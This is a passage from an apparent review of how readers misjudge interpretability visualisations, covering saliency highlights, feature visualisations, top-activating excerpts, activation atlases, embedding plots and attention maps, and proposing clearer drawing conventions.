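A second experiment, with 36 people, used real scores from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the words by averaging each word's contribution over many combinations of words. This time, the only significant effect came from words to the right in the same phrase, which pulled the ratings of pale words towards their own colour but pushed the ratings of medium-coloured words away. The effect varied by about 2.5 units, which could be more than one rating point. The researchers suspect that the results differed because the SHAP scores of adjacent words are related, while random scores are not.

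Both experiments found that neighbours matter, but their results differed on which neighbours matter and in which direction. The experiments also confirmed the effects of word length, exposure, capital letters and grammatical role. But with random scores, neither sentence length nor relative rank had a significant effect.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether saliency maps for text should score single words, since people don't read "New York" as two separate items. Some newer methods score longer stretches of text instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes explanations that link spans of several words and score each link.

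### The display people prefer

Bars removed a bias in the study by Schuff and colleagues, but the medical experts studied by Carvallo and colleagues found bars the least helpful display. Five experts from different specialities each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a model's prediction. Each abstract showed attention weights as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word, or didn't show them at all. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5.

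For systematic reviews, which summarise all the studies on a question, the average rating was 2.58 for background colour and 1.75 for bars. For randomised trials, it was 2.34 for text brightness and 1.62 for bars. Colour and brightness were also rated higher than bars for the two other article types where the paper reports a comparison. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, frustration averaged 49 with bars, 43 with text brightness, 30 with background colour and 28 with no highlighting.

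Carvallo and colleagues asked experts how helpful they found the display, but not which of two words had the larger attention weight, or by how much. The experts' preference for background colour therefore doesn't contradict the principle that designers should choose the most accurately read visual channel, although Carvallo and colleagues say it does because people read lengths better than shades. The preference also doesn't contradict Schuff and colleagues, who found that bars removed a bias but didn't ask which display people liked.

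These bars might have been unpopular for several reasons. Abstracts are much longer than the review sentences in the earlier study, which had at most 11 words and punctuation marks, so the experts had far more bars to look at. The weights, which came from the model's last layer and were averaged over all its heads, may also have been of little use for the task. No display of them had an average rating much above the middle of the scale, whereas the experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 out of 5 on average. If people don't need a number, showing it more precisely is unlikely to help them. With only five experts, one or two people's strong preferences could also have had a large effect on the averages.

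Neither study measured both preference and accuracy, so they don't show whether people tend to prefer the displays they misread. But designers who choose a display only because users say it's helpful could keep the word-length bias without noticing.

### Maps that cover too much or too little

For images, Zhao and colleagues asked people which versions of a saliency map captured an object well. They also sorted the maps by how they failed to match the object, treating everything above the midpoint between a map's lowest and highest scores as highlighted. They counted a map as covering too much if it highlighted at least 75% of the object but no more than 25% of the highlighted area was on the object. They counted it as covering too little if at least 75% of the highlighted area was on the object but no more than 25% of the object was highlighted.

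The preference for maps that covered too much was stronger with contours and heat maps, where viewers could discount the fainter regions, than with masks. Of nine versions of these maps, people accepted an average of 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heat maps and 2.63 with masks.

This tolerance could hide the problem a saliency map is supposed to reveal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a map matches a beagle well enough for a viewer to conclude that the model recognised a beagle, although the model predicted "grass". A viewer who overlooks the highlighted area around the dog would miss the evidence for that prediction.

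However, the instructions may have encouraged participants to tolerate highlighted background. Participants were told to consider whether the highlighted regions covered the object, stayed mostly within it, and included its most characteristic parts. The first and third criteria favor maps that cover more of the object, and only the second counts against highlighting the background. People who wanted to know what the model had relied on might have been stricter.

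When a map covered too much, people accepted more versions of it if its scores were concentrated at a few levels than if they were spread evenly. A compact bright patch looks much the same at many cut-offs, whereas a map with many intermediate scores changes shape as the cut-off moves. A compact patch may therefore seem more convincing, but this doesn't show that it describes the model better. People also accepted more versions when the object had a complicated outline, although the researchers had expected such objects to be harder to judge.

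The participants were 49 online workers with at least an undergraduate degree and 41 college students. Zhao and colleagues warn that machine learning researchers might judge the maps differently, because they know more about how models behave.

### Researchers and current language models

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests how accurately interpretability researchers read highlighted text, or how accurately anyone reads highlights that explain a current language model. Highlighting is still widely used, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* says that highlight explanations most commonly give each token a score, and that researchers have recently adapted such methods to models that generate text. Those models produce many tokens, so the same input word can have a different score for each token of the answer. None of the rating experiments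 covers highlights with more than one set of scores.

The closest recent study is *What's the Difference?* (2025), which asked 50 online participants to find differences between two groups of texts written by a language model. Without help, fewer than 60% noticed a difference involving gender, and only 25% noticed one involving crops. More people found the differences when they also saw a pattern of tokens that pointed to the difference. This shows that information about individual words can help people understand a model's output, but the study didn't test whether they could read amounts from colours.

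Researchers may share the biases found in lay people. The effect of word length seems to come from the area of colour, so knowing how a model works may not remove it. Researchers also have expectations about which words should activate a feature, and these could affect their judgements just as opinions about emotional words affected the participants' ratings. However, many interpretability tools let users see a token's exact score, and users who read it don't need to judge the shade.

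## Do feature visualisations show how strongly a feature acts?

A feature visualisation can't show how strongly a feature acts, because the image that activates a unit most is the same whether the unit's activations are large or small, and whether or not later layers use those activations.

### From noise to an image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the usual method, called activation maximisation. It searches for an image x that makes a unit's activation f(x) as high as possible. The search starts from random noise and changes all the pixels slightly, again and again, in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

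x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this search generally finds only a local maximum and that researchers have to choose the step size and when to stop.

On its own, the search produces images that look like noise, full of fine patterns that strongly activate the unit but rarely occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints. Some penalise fine detail or blur the image at every step. Others shift, rotate and resize the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit strongly after these changes. The strongest constraints use a separate model of natural images.

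Olah and colleagues also represent the image as wave patterns of different widths, which the search adjusts instead of pixels. They scale the patterns so that coarse and fine ones count equally, and separate colours that tend to vary together in photographs. This rescaling affects which local maximum the search reaches, but not which images are local maxima, and the results look quite different. Most of the published images took 2,560 steps, each with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

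### Where the vividness comes from

Suppose one unit's activation is always a hundredth of another's. On photographs, the first might peak at 2 and the second at 200, but the same image maximises both. Their gradients also differ by a factor of 100, but Adam, the optimiser that Olah and colleagues used, largely cancels this difference by adjusting its steps to the gradient's typical size. Optimising an image for each unit would therefore produce practically the same picture, with the same contrast.

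The calculation that produces a feature visualisation doesn't use the weights that connect the unit to later layers. If those weights were all zero, the unit would have no effect on the network's output, but its visualisation would look the same.

The strength of the colours depends partly on when the search stops. For one figure in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) stopped three of the six searches after 512 steps and the others after 6, 32 and 6. They chose the stopping points by eye and say there is no principled way to do it. More steps would have given similar but oversaturated images.

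Constraints can also add content to the picture. Olah and colleagues warn that when a learned model of natural images guides the search, it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from that model and which from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern about constraints designed by hand. It also describes two newer methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that adjust an image generator's prompt until its output activates the unit. The resulting pictures can look like photographs, but much of that realism comes from the generator.

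A clearer image doesn't necessarily mean a higher activation, even for a single target. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts brain activity, targeting a region known to respond to faces. Repeated searches all produced something face-like, but the clearest face didn't have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This makes the images easier to recognise, but their clarity then partly reflects the researcher's choice.

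### Predicting how units respond to photographs

A visualisation could still help people predict which photographs activate a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using units from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

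In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures fell to about 65% and 73%. People familiar with such networks did no better than lay people, and units that looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than units chosen at random.

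These experiments show that synthetic images contain useful information, but they don't test whether people can judge activation strength. One of the two new photographs always came from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom, so participants never had to tell a strong activation from a moderate one.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different square patch covered. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Five groups of 50 online workers saw different reference images:

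- With synthetic images, they chose correctly about 67% of the time.
- With photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch, they scored 66–67%.
- Without reference images, they scored 60%.

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Two simple rules that ignored the reference images, one to keep the main object visible and one to cover the plainer area, each scored about 63%. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers on the same test. People tended to be more accurate when the two patches differed more in their effect on the unit.

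Photographs may have lost their advantage because both choices now came from the same picture, so participants could no longer look for the one with the more similar subject, as they could in the earlier task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes a related criticism of the task with two different photographs. In its example, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so a participant can rule out one answer without knowing what the unit does detect. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If the task measured only how well people understood the feature, their accuracy should fall to 50% in this control.

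Researchers have also used the task with covered patches to evaluate new methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) recruited 191 people for a version that compared its own images with those of Olah and colleagues and with no images. In all these tasks, a correct answer shows that someone can tell which activation is higher, but not whether they can tell how much higher it is.

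### Separating the picture from the behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They built a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit could, for example, pass on the activation of a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and of a unit that responds to doughnuts when it is synthetic. Visualising the circuit's output then produces a doughnut, although the output does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

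They used this circuit to give every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 another unit's visualisation. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the visualisations show any picture, including the *Mona Lisa*.

A second method needs no classifier because it relies only on how strongly a unit activates. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do. Suppose photographs never take a unit above 10, but the search for a visualisation reaches 50. An attacker can add a term that stays at zero for every photograph and becomes large only when the activation exceeds 10. The search then moves towards whatever pattern the attacker built into that term. Geirhos and colleagues used this method on a layer of ResNet-50. All 512 units produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not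 change.

The gap in activation between synthetic images and photographs varies between networks. It was narrower in a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, where a few photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualisation did.

Most networks contain no such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. For ten classes, they compared the activations that visualisations and photographs of the same class produced in each layer. On their similarity scale, 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of two photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

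Some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, since those layers respond to textures and edges, which a synthetic image needn't reproduce. But the mismatch continued into layers thought to detect parts of objects. The test covered only one network, one visualisation method and units in the last layer, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch is for units in the middle of a network.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that little can be inferred about the rest of a unit's range from its extremes. For example, suppose two units have activations x and x¹⁰, where x runs from 0 to 1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 the first has an activation of 0.8 and the second only 0.11. Someone who knew only the extreme inputs and their activations couldn't tell the units apart, or say whether the activation at x = 0.8 was closer to the maximum or the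 minimum.

The theorem covers neural networks in general. Even if someone knows which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and both values, no method of predicting its other activations can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. This is consistent with the experiments in which people beat chance, because a guess can be right for the units that training happens to produce. But nobody can yet tell in advance which units those are. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and combining them with other methods such as real examples.

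### What ten excerpts leave out

For language models, researchers usually show the real text excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, rather than a synthetic input. These excerpts avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, but they still show only the top of the feature's activation range.

In an invented example, a feature is active in 10,000 excerpts from a large collection of text. Its ten highest activations all come from commentary on chess games in which a player sacrifices a piece, so a researcher labels it "chess sacrifices". The full range looks different:

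| Activation | Number of excerpts | Excerpts about chess | Share about chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| 2 to 4 | 2,500 | 125 | 5% |
| 0 to 2 | 7,000 | 140 | 2% |

Only 393 of the 10,000 excerpts (3.9%) are about chess. The others might describe a company that cuts prices to win customers or a politician who gives up one policy to save another. A better label would be "accepting a loss for a later gain", with a chess sacrifice as an especially clear example.

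Weak activations contribute shorter vectors than strong ones, but there are many more of them. If we count each excerpt at the midpoint of its activation range, the activations add up to 17,240, and chess accounts for 1,331 of this, or 7.7%. Even weighted by strength, the label doesn't describe most of what the feature does, unless weak activations have no effect on the model's output. Testing that would require changing the activations and measuring how the output changes.

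Excerpts from the whole activation range would reveal the problem. Olah and colleagues consider this an important advantage of real examples over optimised ones, because researchers can see what activates a unit to different degrees. Some tools for browsing sparse autoencoder features show excerpts from several activation ranges next to a histogram of how often each range occurs. Without the histogram, showing equal numbers of excerpts from ranges that occur unequally often can also mislead. Two excerpts from each row of the table would give ten, of which three or four would probably be about chess, and a reader might conclude that a third of the feature's activity concerns chess.

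### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a different meaning for it in each collection of text. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the last layer's activation vector for the start marker, treating each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron.

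The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of particular songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these sets, seen alone, would have supported a confident label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But the patterns often changed depending on which collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions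 in activation space. A clear theme in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and within it, similar sentences lie close together. The furthest sentences in any direction often come from the same small cluster, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when they removed these outliers. Some annotators were also much quicker to see patterns than others.

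Bolukbasi and colleagues found better evidence of real meaning when they looked at the whole range of activations. They divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. For neuron 275, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as the activation rose. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none. So BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, though the top ten sentences may not reveal it.

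The study used one older model and a single vector for each sentence, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with sparse autoencoder features. Those features still need testing on more than one collection of text, because the top excerpts can only come from the text the researcher searched.

### The activation atlas

An activation atlas combines feature visualisation with an embedding plot to give an overview of a whole layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues built one by running a million photographs through InceptionV1 and keeping one activation vector from a random position in each. They placed the vectors on a plane with UMAP, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an image for each average. The result looks like a continuous map on which animal heads blend into fur, then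 legs, then sand and water.

| Part of the atlas | What it encodes | What it doesn't encode |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a cell | Which activation vectors are near neighbours, according to UMAP | How different two distant cells are |
| Size of a cell | How many of the sampled vectors fell into it | How strong those activations are, or how much they matter |
| Image in a cell | The direction of the average vector | The norm of the average, or how much the vectors in the cell vary |
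| Class label | The class that the cell is estimated to support most | How much it supports that class |

The formula for the images shows why they omit strength. If v is a cell's average vector and h is the activation vector that a candidate image produces, the search maximises

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖‖v‖)ⁿ

The score is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine similarity, which puts more emphasis on direction. If a cell's average vector v becomes ten times as long, every candidate image's score becomes ten times as large, so the same image still scores highest. Two cells whose averages point the same way therefore get the same picture, even if one average is ten times as strong.

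Averaging can also create a direction that no photograph produced. If half the vectors in a cell are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the image shows a blend of two patterns that never occurred together. Carter and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen grid size can hide important features in this way. They also note that a smooth path across the map, such as from one person to a crowd, needn't be smooth in the original space.

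Cell size depends on the photographs as well as the network. If the collection had twice as many photographs of dogs, the cells for fur would probably grow, even though the network hadn't changed.

Carter and colleagues choose each cell's label by estimating how much each activation vector in the cell raises the score of every class, then averaging the estimates. In early layers, the estimates are very small and the top class is fairly arbitrary, but the labels look as definite as those in later layers. One group of cells showing windows strongly supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more.

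A separate version of the atlas for a single class does show the estimated effect. Cells that contribute more to that class are more opaque. Cells that count against it are completely transparent, so they look the same as cells with no effect.

Another version compares two classes and shows the difference between their estimated contributions by horizontal position, the visual channel people read most accurately. Carter and colleagues used these plots to find image patches that might change the network's answer. For example, the plot comparing grey whales with great white sharks included a cell that resembled both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and gums. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as a great white shark.

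The researchers tested ten patches for each of several comparisons, using 1,000 photographs each time, and the patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two in five cases. A patch of noodles was less effective at changing the classification from frying pan to wok, and the cells showing noodles were closer to the centre of that plot, where the estimated difference is smaller. The researchers chose these examples because they looked promising, and they note that some patterns in the plots don't change the classification in this way when added to a photograph.

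## Which drawing conventions reduce misreading?

Experiments on readers support only a few drawing conventions. Most of the others follow from the mathematics of the picture or rest on expert advice. De Bodt and colleagues give the fullest advice for embedding plots, a list of 20 recommendations that draws on their experience making such plots. They add that studies of how people use the plots are relatively rare.

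### Gaps that look measurable

De Bodt and colleagues advise authors to remove tick marks and axis labels such as "t-SNE 1" from t-SNE and UMAP plots. Tick marks suggest that readers can measure the distance between two points. The individual axes have no meaning, because rotating either kind of layout changes nothing that the method tries to preserve. A circular frame avoids singling out a horizontal and a vertical direction.

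PCA axes have a meaning, and the recommended label gives the variance each axis explains, as in "PC1 (13%)" and "PC2 (10%)". Readers can then work out how much distance is missing. These two axes together explain 23% of the variance, so the root-mean-square distance on the plot is √0.23, or 48%, of its true value.

Both axes should also have the same scale, which researchers usually have to set themselves. Some instead scale each axis of a PCA plot to a variance of 1. Distances are then in standard deviations, and a difference of one standard deviation looks as large along a minor axis as along the main axis, so the caption needs to mention the scaling.

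Removing tick marks probably won't stop people from comparing gaps. Montello and colleagues showed students plain clouds of dots, and the students still treated nearness as similarity. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend telling readers that clusters' relative positions and the distances between them may not be meaningful. This warning is accurate, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes how people read the plot. Casasanto's experiments give some reason to doubt that it would, because people's judgements shifted with a distance that carried no information.

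Experts disagree about whether an embedding plot should look like a map. De Bodt and colleagues suggest that serif fonts and map-like colours could remind readers that maps distort. Wootton, Bromley and Setlur (2026) warn in *PTOLEMY* that readers also bring habits from maps that are wrong for an embedding plot. On a street map, for instance, a place that looks twice as far away usually is. Neither work tests the effect of map-like styling, but it seems risky because judging distance this way misleads readers of a UMAP plot.

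### Which readings to trust

Wootton and colleagues built a tool that helps data analysts keep track of what they have tried. It shows each step of an analysis as a point on a UMAP plot, with similar steps close together. They rank what users can infer from the plot, from most to least trustworthy:

1. **Local proximity:** Points close together stand for similar analyses.
2. **Cluster membership:** Points in the same group use related variables and operations.
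3. **Global distance:** Points far apart are unrelated, but a pair twice as far apart isn't twice as unrelated.
4. **Empty regions:** A blank area may be unexplored, or it may be an artefact of the projection.
5. **Absolute position:** The axes are arbitrary, though a fixed layout lets users remember where a point was.

The order broadly fits the mathematics of UMAP, but second place is too high for clusters. Wootton and colleagues reason that clusters consist of neighbours and so are as reliable as neighbours. But a plot can show the right neighbours and still greatly exaggerate how separate the groups are, as Bergam and colleagues showed with their impostor data.

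One of the tool's own features is inconsistent with the ranking. It measures the area that a series of steps covers on the map and alerts the user when a new step sharply enlarges that area. The alert relies on long distances, which Wootton and colleagues call a weak cue.

In the study, 12 people used the map, a nested list and an alphabetical grid. All 12 ranked the map first for seeing which parts of the analysis they had covered. But one participant found it "hard to tell why things are apart" and didn't know what the distance measured. The study collected ratings of the displays but didn't check whether participants read distances correctly.

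### Neighbours and groups that the plot gets wrong

Authors can report how well a plot preserves neighbours. One common measure is how many of each vector's 10 nearest neighbours in the original space are also among its 10 nearest on the plot. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting such a number when a paper's argument relies heavily on the plot.

A count of matching neighbours needs a baseline. If 5,000 points were placed at random, an average of only 0.02 of a point's 10 nearest neighbours on the plot would also be among its 10 nearest vectors, so a result of 3 is far better than chance. But the other 7 neighbours on the plot still aren't among the 10 nearest vectors. De Bodt and colleagues point out that the best possible result for a dataset is usually unknown, so it's hard to say whether 3 is good enough.

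The average score for how well a plot preserves each point's neighbours can also be high even if one region scores badly. Colouring each point by its own score can show where this happens. If colour already shows each point's class, this requires a second copy of the plot.

Lines between points can show where a plot has torn a group apart. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, start by linking each point to its 15 nearest neighbours in the original data. Some of these links are misleading because noise can connect two separate groups. To find them, the method gives each link a curvature:

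κ = 1 − W

Here W is the average number of links it takes to move one end's neighbours onto the other end's neighbours by the shortest routes. If both ends have the same neighbours, W is 0 and κ is 1. If their neighbours are otherwise unconnected, each move takes three links, so κ is −2. A link with low curvature connects two groups that have few other links between them, and the method treats it as longer than it is. At the setting used in the experiments, the method keeps a link's length if its curvature is 1, doubles it at 0, and multiplies it by about 21 at −1.

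Saidi and colleagues then draw the shortest third of the links, by this new measure, on top of any embedding plot. If one of these lines crosses a wide gap, the plot has probably separated points that belong together.

| Artificial dataset | Links between separate groups, all links | Links between separate groups, shortest third |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | 139.7 | 1.9 |
| Rings in three dimensions | 623.0 | 54.8 |
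| Crescents | 166.8 | 10.2 |

Keeping a random third of the links would also cut the errors to a third, so the method's improvement is smaller than it appears in the table. For the rings, the method made about a quarter as many errors as a random third would. On a set of blood cells, it reduced the number of links between different cell types by a factor of nearly 7, or a little over 2 compared with a random third.

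Readers would probably notice these lines, since drawn links outweighed distance in the experiment by Fabrikant and colleagues. But they would presumably believe incorrect links too. The lines also can't show the opposite error, where the plot puts dissimilar vectors side by side.

Saidi and colleagues also use their measure to make a layout. One setting controls how strongly the layout emphasises clusters, and raising that setting increases the guaranteed distance between groups. The gaps therefore depend partly on the setting and shouldn't be read as amounts.

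Showing plots from several methods can expose some errors if the methods work differently. t-SNE and UMAP produced similar plots of the impostor data, so showing both would not have revealed the problem. It would be better to pair either one with PCA or multidimensional scaling. De Bodt and colleagues also advise authors to say which settings they tried. This matters because 8 of the 12 practitioners Jeon and colleagues interviewed had tuned t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get an attractive or easily interpreted plot with well-separated clusters.

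Drawing order can hide a group of points. If software draws 4,500 grey points after 500 red ones, the grey points cover the red ones wherever they overlap. Drawing small, partly transparent points in random order reduces this problem.

Labels can also mislead readers. *InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) describes software that divides an embedding plot into groups and labels each with the original attributes that most distinguish it from the whole dataset. These labels give readers information they can't get from position. But the groups have to be compact on the plot, so if t-SNE has split a continuous range in two, each half may get its own label and look like a real category.

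### Methods that preserve other properties

Some newer methods are designed to keep information that UMAP discards. densMAP is a version of UMAP that also preserves density, so a cluster whose vectors vary more should take up more room. PaCMAP and UMATO are meant to preserve more of the overall arrangement, including the distances between points that aren't neighbours.

Jeon and colleagues show plots in which densMAP and UMATO preserve distances and densities better than t-SNE and UMAP do. However, their example data have only two dimensions, so a perfect plot was possible. Activation vectors with hundreds of dimensions are much harder to plot, because no method can preserve all their distances on a flat page. Switching to densMAP or UMATO may reduce distortion, but the plot still needs a measure of how much remains.

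### Shades that readers can't compare

A heat map needs a colour bar with numbers at both ends. Related panels should share the same scale so that equal weights get equal colours, though readers can still misjudge the shade.

A fixed scale from 0 to 1 makes most weights invisible in a long text. One solution is to show how each weight compares with an equal share. If a head can draw on n tokens and gives one of them a weight of α, the colour can show

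log₂(nα)

Attention weights can be plotted as the base-2 logarithm of their ratio to an equal share, so that an equal share gives 0, twice that share gives 1, and half gives −1. With 1,000 tokens, a weight of 0.02 gives about 4.3 and a weight of 0.0005 gives −1, so both are visible. De Bodt and colleagues recommend a diverging colour scale, with a neutral colour in the middle, for data that have a meaningful midpoint, which here is the equal share. The drawback is that equal steps in colour stand for equal ratios, so the weights should also be printed on the colour bar or in the cells.

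Exact zeros in an attention map need a separate mark. Softmax gives every available token a positive weight, so apart from rounding, an exact zero means the head couldn't attend to the token. If zeros and tiny weights are both white, readers can't tell unavailable tokens from those given almost no weight. Pale grey hatching would mark the zeros less obtrusively than the bright red in *iScore*.

Exact numbers spare readers from having to judge shades. In *iScore*, users can point at a dot in a scatter plot of summaries to see its scores. Pointing doesn't work in print, and it takes effort on a screen. A participant in the study by Wootton and colleagues preferred the list to the map partly because the list showed names without "a bunch of hovering". An attention map of 10 tokens has room for all 100 weights, but a map of 100 tokens would need 10,000, so the author has to choose which rows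 to print in full.

Bars are another option when the argument depends on amounts. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment, bars removed the effect of word length, though the medical experts studied by Carvallo and colleagues found them less helpful than colour. A good compromise might be colour for the whole text and bars for the few words whose scores the author compares.

An attention map meant to show how much each token adds to a head's output should plot the attention weight multiplied by the norm of the transformed value vector, instead of the weight alone. Heads in the same layer all add to the same activation vector, so their maps can then share a scale.

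### Features shown only at their peak

A feature's top excerpts should appear beside a histogram of its activations and examples from several activation levels. These additions would have shown that the invented label "chess sacrifices" was too narrow.

If all the excerpts are chosen at random, readers might miss what the feature responds to most strongly. Only 3.9% of the active excerpts in that example were about chess, so ten random ones would have a 67% chance of including none. Showing both kinds of excerpt avoids this, if each group is labeled with its activation range and the number of excerpts in that range.

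The histogram can also mislead because feature activations are often so unevenly distributed that authors use a logarithmic scale for the counts. In the chess example, the lowest range has 7,000 excerpts and the highest has 20, but on a logarithmic scale starting at 1, the highest range's bar would be about a third as tall as the lowest's. Printing the counts above the bars helps readers avoid misjudging the difference.

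*iScore* uses a similar idea for its models' scores. It plots each new summary among the training examples, with histograms along both axes, so users can see whether a score is typical or extreme.

The evidence for looking at the whole range, such as the work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, is about the features themselves. It doesn't show that people form more accurate beliefs when they see a histogram.

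### Does advice change anything?

Written advice has not ended the misuse of t-SNE and UMAP, which persisted after two well-known guides appeared. The interviews by Jeon and colleagues suggest that many people choose a method without reading such guides. Five of the 12 practitioners said that colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP. One had used UMAP "without verification" because an adviser suggested it. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Five of the eight specialists blamed software libraries, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained code and the alternatives are hard to find and run.

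Changing the software might do more than another guide. By default, a plotting function could leave out tick marks for UMAP, use equal scales and print the share of preserved neighbours. An attention-map function could show a warning when panels have different scales. These changes would reach authors who never read about the problem. They would help readers less, since readers would still have to understand what the printed number means.

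### Letting software choose the method

Jeon and colleagues go further and propose, with some reluctance, that software should choose the method. Their imagined library, VoyagerDR, would take the user's data and task, such as comparing the distances between clusters, and choose the method and settings expected to work best. They think this is feasible because researchers have already tested which methods suit which tasks, and a recent system can predict the most accurate method from a dataset's complexity.

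The main benefit of letting the library choose the method and its settings would be to make cherry-picking harder, because authors couldn't keep adjusting the perplexity until the clusters look clean. People who don't know how the methods differ would also get a suitable method.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that users would lose some control and might never learn how the methods work. The best choice also depends on priorities that can't be inferred from the data, such as whether speed matters more than accuracy. They suggest that the library explain its choices by default and include an interactive guide.

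The library would also need a good definition of "best". In *DumbleDR*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2021) asked people to pick out good and misleading plots of image datasets, then used those judgements to rank plots of new data. This could help predict which plots people will choose. But people tend to prefer clearly separated clusters, so software that learns from their preferences could favour plots that exaggerate the separation.

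A more basic limit of automation is that a published figure's author specifies the task, but a reader may have a different one. If the library chooses UMAP because the author wants to find clusters, a reader can still compare the distances between them.

### Two redrawn examples

Suppose that a head processes the words "The cat sat down", and each word can draw only on itself and earlier words. The plotting code gives unavailable words a weight of zero, then stretches each row to fill the colour scale. These are the resulting shades, from 0 for white to 1 for dark blue:

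| Attending word | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 |
| down | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

In the map, "The" appears to matter most everywhere, and "down" appears to give no weight to "cat". The shading also puts two weights in the wrong order, which readers couldn't detect. The white cell for "cat" in the last row stands for 0.08, while the faintly blue cell for "sat" in the row above stands for 0.06. This happened because the last row has no unavailable words, so its smallest real weight became white.

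The redrawn version has two panels, one for weights and one for contributions. The weights have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, and the contributions have a scale from 0 to 0.5 shared by all heads in the layer. Hatching marks unavailable words, and the right margin shows the equal share for each row. Every cell contains its number. The table combines the two panels, with each contribution in brackets. The norms of the transformed value vectors are 0.1, 2, 1.5 and 1.

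| Attending word | The | cat | sat | down | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 (0.10) | hatched | hatched | hatched | 1.00 |
| cat | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.10 (0.20) | hatched | hatched | 0.50 |
| sat | 0.70 (0.07) | 0.24 (0.48) | 0.06 (0.09) | hatched | 0.33 |
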